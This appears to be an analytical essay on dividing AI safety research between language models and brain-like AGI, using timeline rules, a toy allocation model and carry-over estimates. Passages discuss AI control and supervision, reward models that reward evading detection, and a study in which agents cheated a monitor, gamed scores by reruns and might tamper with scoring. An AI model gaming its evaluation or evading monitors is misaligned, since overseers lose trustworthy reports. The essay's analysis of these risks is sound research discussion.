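This probability reaches 50% when t = T, which gives Alexander's nine and 16 years. It reaches 25% when t = T/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Under this rule, even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should give a 25% chance that the paradigm arrives within three to five years.

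The history of the field is a weak test of the rule. Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, to 1967. In 1976, nine years later, the rule would have given a 50% chance of a successor by 1985 and a 79% chance by 2010, when deep learning arrived. In 2013, three years into deep learning, it would have given a 50% chance of a successor by 2016, and the transformer came in 2017. Both dates fit the rule, but most other dates would have fit too, because the rule predicts such wide ranges. For T = 9, the central 90% range runs from about six months to 171 years.

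The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024. If they count as a new paradigm, T is 2 and the 25% point is eight months away. If the paradigm is neural networks in general, T is about 70 and the 25% point is 23 years away.

Alexander thinks the rule is more likely to be too slow than too fast, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will increasingly help them. He also notes that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the hardware. But he expects leading laboratories to avoid new paradigms as long as making language models larger keeps improving them, which would delay a successor. Companies like Ineffable Intelligence may not face that delay, because their investors are paying for a different approach now.

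Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is much narrower than the rule's. With T at 9 or 16, the rule gives a 24% to 36% chance of a successor within five years and a 26% to 39% chance that it takes more than 25. That leaves less than 40% for the years between, when Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will probably arrive. He doubts it will arrive within five years, given the current state of the research, though he points out that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. His estimate uses much more information than Alexander's, but it is one person's judgement about a design he has long favoured.

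Surveys of researchers have addressed a slightly different question. TechSpot reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 AI researchers in its 2025 survey whether adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. Of these, 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely". According to Teun van der Weij's summary of the survey, 67% of respondents were academic and 19% corporate, so people at the laboratories that build the largest models had little influence on the result. The survey also predates the large gains of 2026.

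The 76% is not the probability that AGI will learn as people do, because a researcher who doubts that scaling is enough may still expect language models to succeed with a better memory or some way of updating their weights. The Decoder reports that the accompanying study lists the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings of current systems. Fixing that would probably produce the hybrid of the two models, which still begins with human text.

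How to divide the research depends partly on the chance that AGI will be a human-like learner. With T = 9, the rule gives a 53% chance of a successor within ten years. If half of the possible successors are human-like learners, and there is a 25% chance that language models reach AGI first, then the chance that AGI will be a human-like learner is about 0.53 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 20%. The 50% and 25% figures are invented, and reasonable people could halve or double the result.

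### Dividing 1,000 imaginary researchers

Suppose the field has 1,000 safety researchers, of whom 950 work on fixed-objective training and 50 on human-like learning. Suppose also that AGI has an 80% chance of following the first model and a 20% chance of following the second. These numbers are invented too, though the 950-to-50 split is close to Byrnes's estimates of how lopsided the field is.

Research usually has diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest and most important parts. One simple way to represent this is a logarithm, which makes every doubling of the workforce equally valuable. The expected value of the field's work is then

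V = 0.8 ln(950) + 0.2 ln(50)

The slope of ln(N) is 1/N, so one more researcher on fixed-objective training adds 0.8/950, or about 0.00084. One more on human-like learning adds 0.2/50, or 0.004, which is 4.75 times as much. This advantage would last until the split matched the probabilities, with 800 people on fixed-objective training and 200 on human-like learning.

This assumes that work on language models is worthless if AGI turns out to be a human-like learner. If a share s of it carries over, the second problem in effect has 50 + 950s researchers. Another person on fixed-objective training now helps with both problems, and the two options are equally valuable when

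0.8/950 + 0.2s/(50 + 950s) = 0.2/(50 + 950s)

Rearranging gives 190(1 − s) = 40 + 760s, so s = 150/950, or about 16%. At that value, the work of 150 people carries over, which brings the second group up to the 200 it should have had.

| Share that carries over | Value of the next researcher on human-like learning, relative to fixed-objective training | Best number on human-like learning |
|---|---|---|
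| 0% | 4.75 | 200 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 158 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 111 |
| 16% | 1.0 | 50 |

The advantage disappears when the share of work that carries over reaches p₂ − p₁N₂/N₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two models and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people working on them. This break-even share rises quickly with the probability of human-like learning. It is about 5% when that probability is 10% and about 37% when the probability is 40%.

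The two problems may also differ in how much progress each doubling produces. If a doubling produces only half as much on the human-like AGI problem, because researchers can't yet experiment on such a system, the initial advantage falls from 4.75 to about 2.4, and it disappears when 6% of the other work carries over. If a doubling produces about a fifth as much, there is no initial advantage.

Byrnes thinks the problem is more tractable than this because, as he guesses in *Foom & Doom 2*, the genome builds compassion and norm-following into people with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. A small group might find that much, but it would have much more to find if the evolutionary psychologists are right about the cortex.

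The time available also matters. Suppose AGI arrives in five years if it is a language model and in 15 if it is a human-like learner. With the same staffing, the field would do 4,750 researcher-years of work on language models and 750 on human-like learners. An extra researcher-year on human-like learners would then be worth 0.2/750 divided by 0.8/4,750, or about 1.6 times as much as one on language models.

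Researchers may also be able to switch later. If 500 people moved to human-like learning two years before it produced AGI, they would add 1,000 researcher-years to the 750. A year of work on human-like learning today would then be worth about 0.7 times as much as a year on language models. So the case for moving people now depends heavily on how much warning they will get and whether rushed work can replace slower work.

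### How much work would carry over

No one has measured how much of the research would carry over to AGI, so the ratings below are judgements. They assume that AGI will be a human-like learner with no pretraining on human text. Every rating would be higher for a hybrid that started as a language model.

| Research on language models | What could still be used | What could be lost | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
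| AI-assisted supervision | Debate and other ways of helping a human judge | Spot checks by a weaker AI that hasn't learned what the stronger one has | Low |
| Interpretability | General methods for finding concepts in a network | Catalogues of one model's features, and reading its written reasoning | Moderate |
| Tests | Test scenarios, secure environments and experience with systems that cheat | Certificates based on a single test before release | Moderate |
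| Reward design | Lessons about how systems exploit a reward | Reward models that only work with gentle optimisation | Low |
| Governance | Incident reporting, liability and emergency plans | Rules that depend on finding very large data centres | Moderate |

Byrnes gives three reasons in *Foom & Doom 2* for thinking that AI-assisted supervision won't help with brain-like AGI. The first is that developers need a trustworthy supervisor to start with. He thinks that language models are trustworthy enough but not capable enough, and that nobody knows how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy.

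He also thinks supervision would corrupt the supervisor. The weaker system has to learn the concepts and options that the stronger one keeps inventing in order to follow it, and its own aims may shift as it learns them. A frozen supervisor would avoid this, but might not understand what it was checking.

Byrnes's third reason is that a slower, weaker AI would struggle to spot-check a stronger one, even if it checked only one decision in a thousand. If the stronger system has spent six months planning a company, each decision depends on everything it has learned about that company. He argues that checking a single decision would take almost as much work as redoing the whole project.

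The third reason seems overstated. Auditors check companies they couldn't run themselves by asking for records and comparing them with outside evidence such as bank statements. A supervisor could check payments and contracts the same way, though it would do worse with a strategy whose results won't appear for years. The second reason is harder to answer, because a supervisor that doesn't know a concept can't tell which records to ask for.

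Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic that safety methods will carry over to a new kind of AGI. In his reply to *Foom & Doom 2*, he adds control to the methods he expects to survive. Control means precautions that should work even if an AI is trying to defeat them. Secure environments and limits on access seem likely to be useful with any design, although a more capable system would need stronger ones. He also expects a weaker version of any new kind of AGI to come first, which would give researchers something to test their methods on.

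Tests are already less reliable than the table might suggest. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed. AAAI (2025) lists assessing systems whose behaviour changes over long deployments as an open research challenge. Work on that challenge would apply almost directly to human-like learners, even if it used language models.

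Reward models trained on human judgements may be the least useful thing to inherit, because they reward an agent for not getting caught as much as for behaving well. Work on reward design could carry over well in the opposite direction, to language models. If developers keep expanding the RL stage of training, they will need better reward functions whatever form AGI takes.

Governance depends on an unusual prediction by Byrnes, who guesses that human-level brain-like AGI will run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers will even be able to train it on one. If he is right, tens of thousands of people could build it, and regulators who monitored large data centres would miss most of them. The guess is hard to reconcile with the size of the human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 3,000 cards with 32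 gigabytes each. Byrnes could reply that a computer needn't store every connection, but nobody has shown how few would be enough.

An overall carry-over above 16% seems quite possible, and would remove the advantage in the invented example. But the average can be high even when some necessary work is missing. If a safe human-like AGI needs a good reward function, better interpretability can't fully make up for the lack of one. This favours moving people specifically to reward design and the study of social drives, and leaving most interpretability researchers where they are.

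### Why concentrate on language models

If language models reach AGI first, mistakes with them will matter first, and work that helps only with a later design may come too late. Byrnes replies that such systems would then invent the more dangerous kind. He adds that getting AGI from language models would probably require much more RL and open-ended learning, which would remove what makes them fairly safe. If so, the best near-term research would look less like today's work on frozen chatbots, but researchers would still be studying language models and could do so by experiment.

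Another argument is that safe language models could do most of the later safety research. A researcher who spends this year making them trustworthy might contribute more to the safety of human-like AGI than one who studies it directly.

Evidence that language models can help with their own alignment has grown quickly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), language model agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

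In a broader study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of the model read the literature, proposed ways to train a small target model, ran the training and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the copies could work for up to 48 hours.

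Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so it fell to zero if the model failed to improve on even one. This made it harder for the agents to succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

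The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had not optimised for, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the methods with 30 proposals for seven of the failures, written by 28 experienced safety researchers who had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

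The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. In a fairer comparison, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so this kind of human guidance added little.

Chen and colleagues also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is a small example of a model aligning a stronger one. But they didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive further RL, during which Byrnes expects good conduct to wear away.

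A monitor caught agents cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those, the agents had just re-run the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring.

The study's main limit is that its agents need something to measure. Every failure it studied had benchmarks, and every method had a model to train. Neither exists yet for human-like AGI. Researchers could fill part of this gap by building benchmarks from small RL agents, with loopholes that a good reward function would close, and having language models search for such functions. Success would be encouraging, but not conclusive evidence about more capable agents.

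Automation could even strengthen the case for moving people. In the invented example, suppose agents make the workforce on language models ten times as large but can't help with human-like learning. The next human researcher is then worth 47.5 times as much on human-like learning as on language models, unless their work on language models keeps the agents trustworthy. If agents become good at both problems before the new paradigm arrives, today's human work on either will matter much less. Byrnes doubts they will become good enough. He expects language models to remain useful tools for researchers, much like programming software, and he thinks a brain-like AGI capable of real safety research would find it easier to invent superintelligence than to make it safe.

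### Why hedge

In 2025 Byrnes estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety, alignment and governance saw language models on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complained that many of them admitted AI methods might change a great deal, but then answered every other question as if they wouldn't.

A field can become lopsided even if everyone in it is reasonable. If 1,000 researchers each think there is an 80% chance that language models are the better stand-in for future AGI, and each works on the likelier model, all 1,000 will work on language models. The group would do better if some of them worked on the model they think is probably wrong. Funders can arrange this more easily than individual researchers, who may not want to spend their careers on a model with a 20% chance of being right.

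Hedging also makes sense if the work takes a long time. Studies of how infants develop concern for others take years, and adding researchers won't shorten them. Researchers also have to be trained in both neuroscience and RL. These are good reasons to doubt that 500 language-model researchers could switch in the last two years and do the same work.

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in zero to two years, with perhaps 30 person-years of research or fewer in between. He reasons that a system which learns from scratch doesn't get a head start from human text, so it has to do most of the hard work before it impresses anyone. It might then pass human level quickly, as AlphaZero did at board games.

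Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years looks too confident. Greenblatt expects weaker versions to appear first, and he notes that the move from agents like MuZero to language models caused no large jump in benchmark scores. Board games also have exact rules and instant results, unlike companies or research programmes. Even so, if Alexander is right that developers can immediately give a new paradigm enormous computing power, researchers should expect less warning than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

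Research on brain-like methods could also help developers build them sooner. In the example with 15 years to go, one extra researcher adds 15 researcher-years to a group that would then produce 51 a year. If that person's discoveries brought AGI forward by more than about three and a half months, the group would lose more researcher-years than the person had added. Most safety researchers have a far smaller effect on timelines, but someone who worked out how the cortex learns might speed up AGI by that much.

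To manage this risk, Byrnes wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the drives, before anyone works out the cortex's learning algorithm. Drives and learning ability aren't fully separate, since curiosity is a drive and a better curiosity reward could make an agent more capable. Still, funders could reasonably support work on what an agent should find rewarding and refuse work on how it could learn faster. They should check what a project actually does, because Byrnes finds that people developing new paradigms often describe their work as improving robustness or controllability.

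Work on language models carries the same kind of risk. RL from human feedback made models easier to control, and it also made them much better products.

### Observations that should change the split

Several findings would be good reasons to move researchers, and some of them are cheap to look for.

- **Measured carry-over.** Researchers could take 20 safety methods developed on language models and try them on small agents that plan with a learned value function. If only one worked, the case for hedging would be much stronger than if ten did. The agents would need to be varied, since a method might work in one game and nowhere else.
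- **Stalled scaling.** If language models stopped improving for a year despite much more computation, more people should move to human-like learning. Alexander expects laboratories to start trying rival proposals within months of such a stall.
- **Success without human text.** An agent that learned language or useful science from its own experience would be a strong reason to move people quickly, especially if it needed little computing power.
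- **Deep learning on the job by language models.** If models kept updating their weights for months and built new concepts on earlier ones, researchers should move from testing frozen models to studying hybrids. If frozen models did the same with notes alone, the current split would look better.
- **Automated research without a benchmark.** If agents solved a safety problem that had no score to optimise, and human experts confirmed the solution, it would be more reasonable to leave the later work to them.
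- **A slow or sudden start.** If early human-like learners improved gradually over several years, many researchers could wait and switch later. If a small group went from toy problems to broad competence in a few months, there would be very little time left to move anyone.
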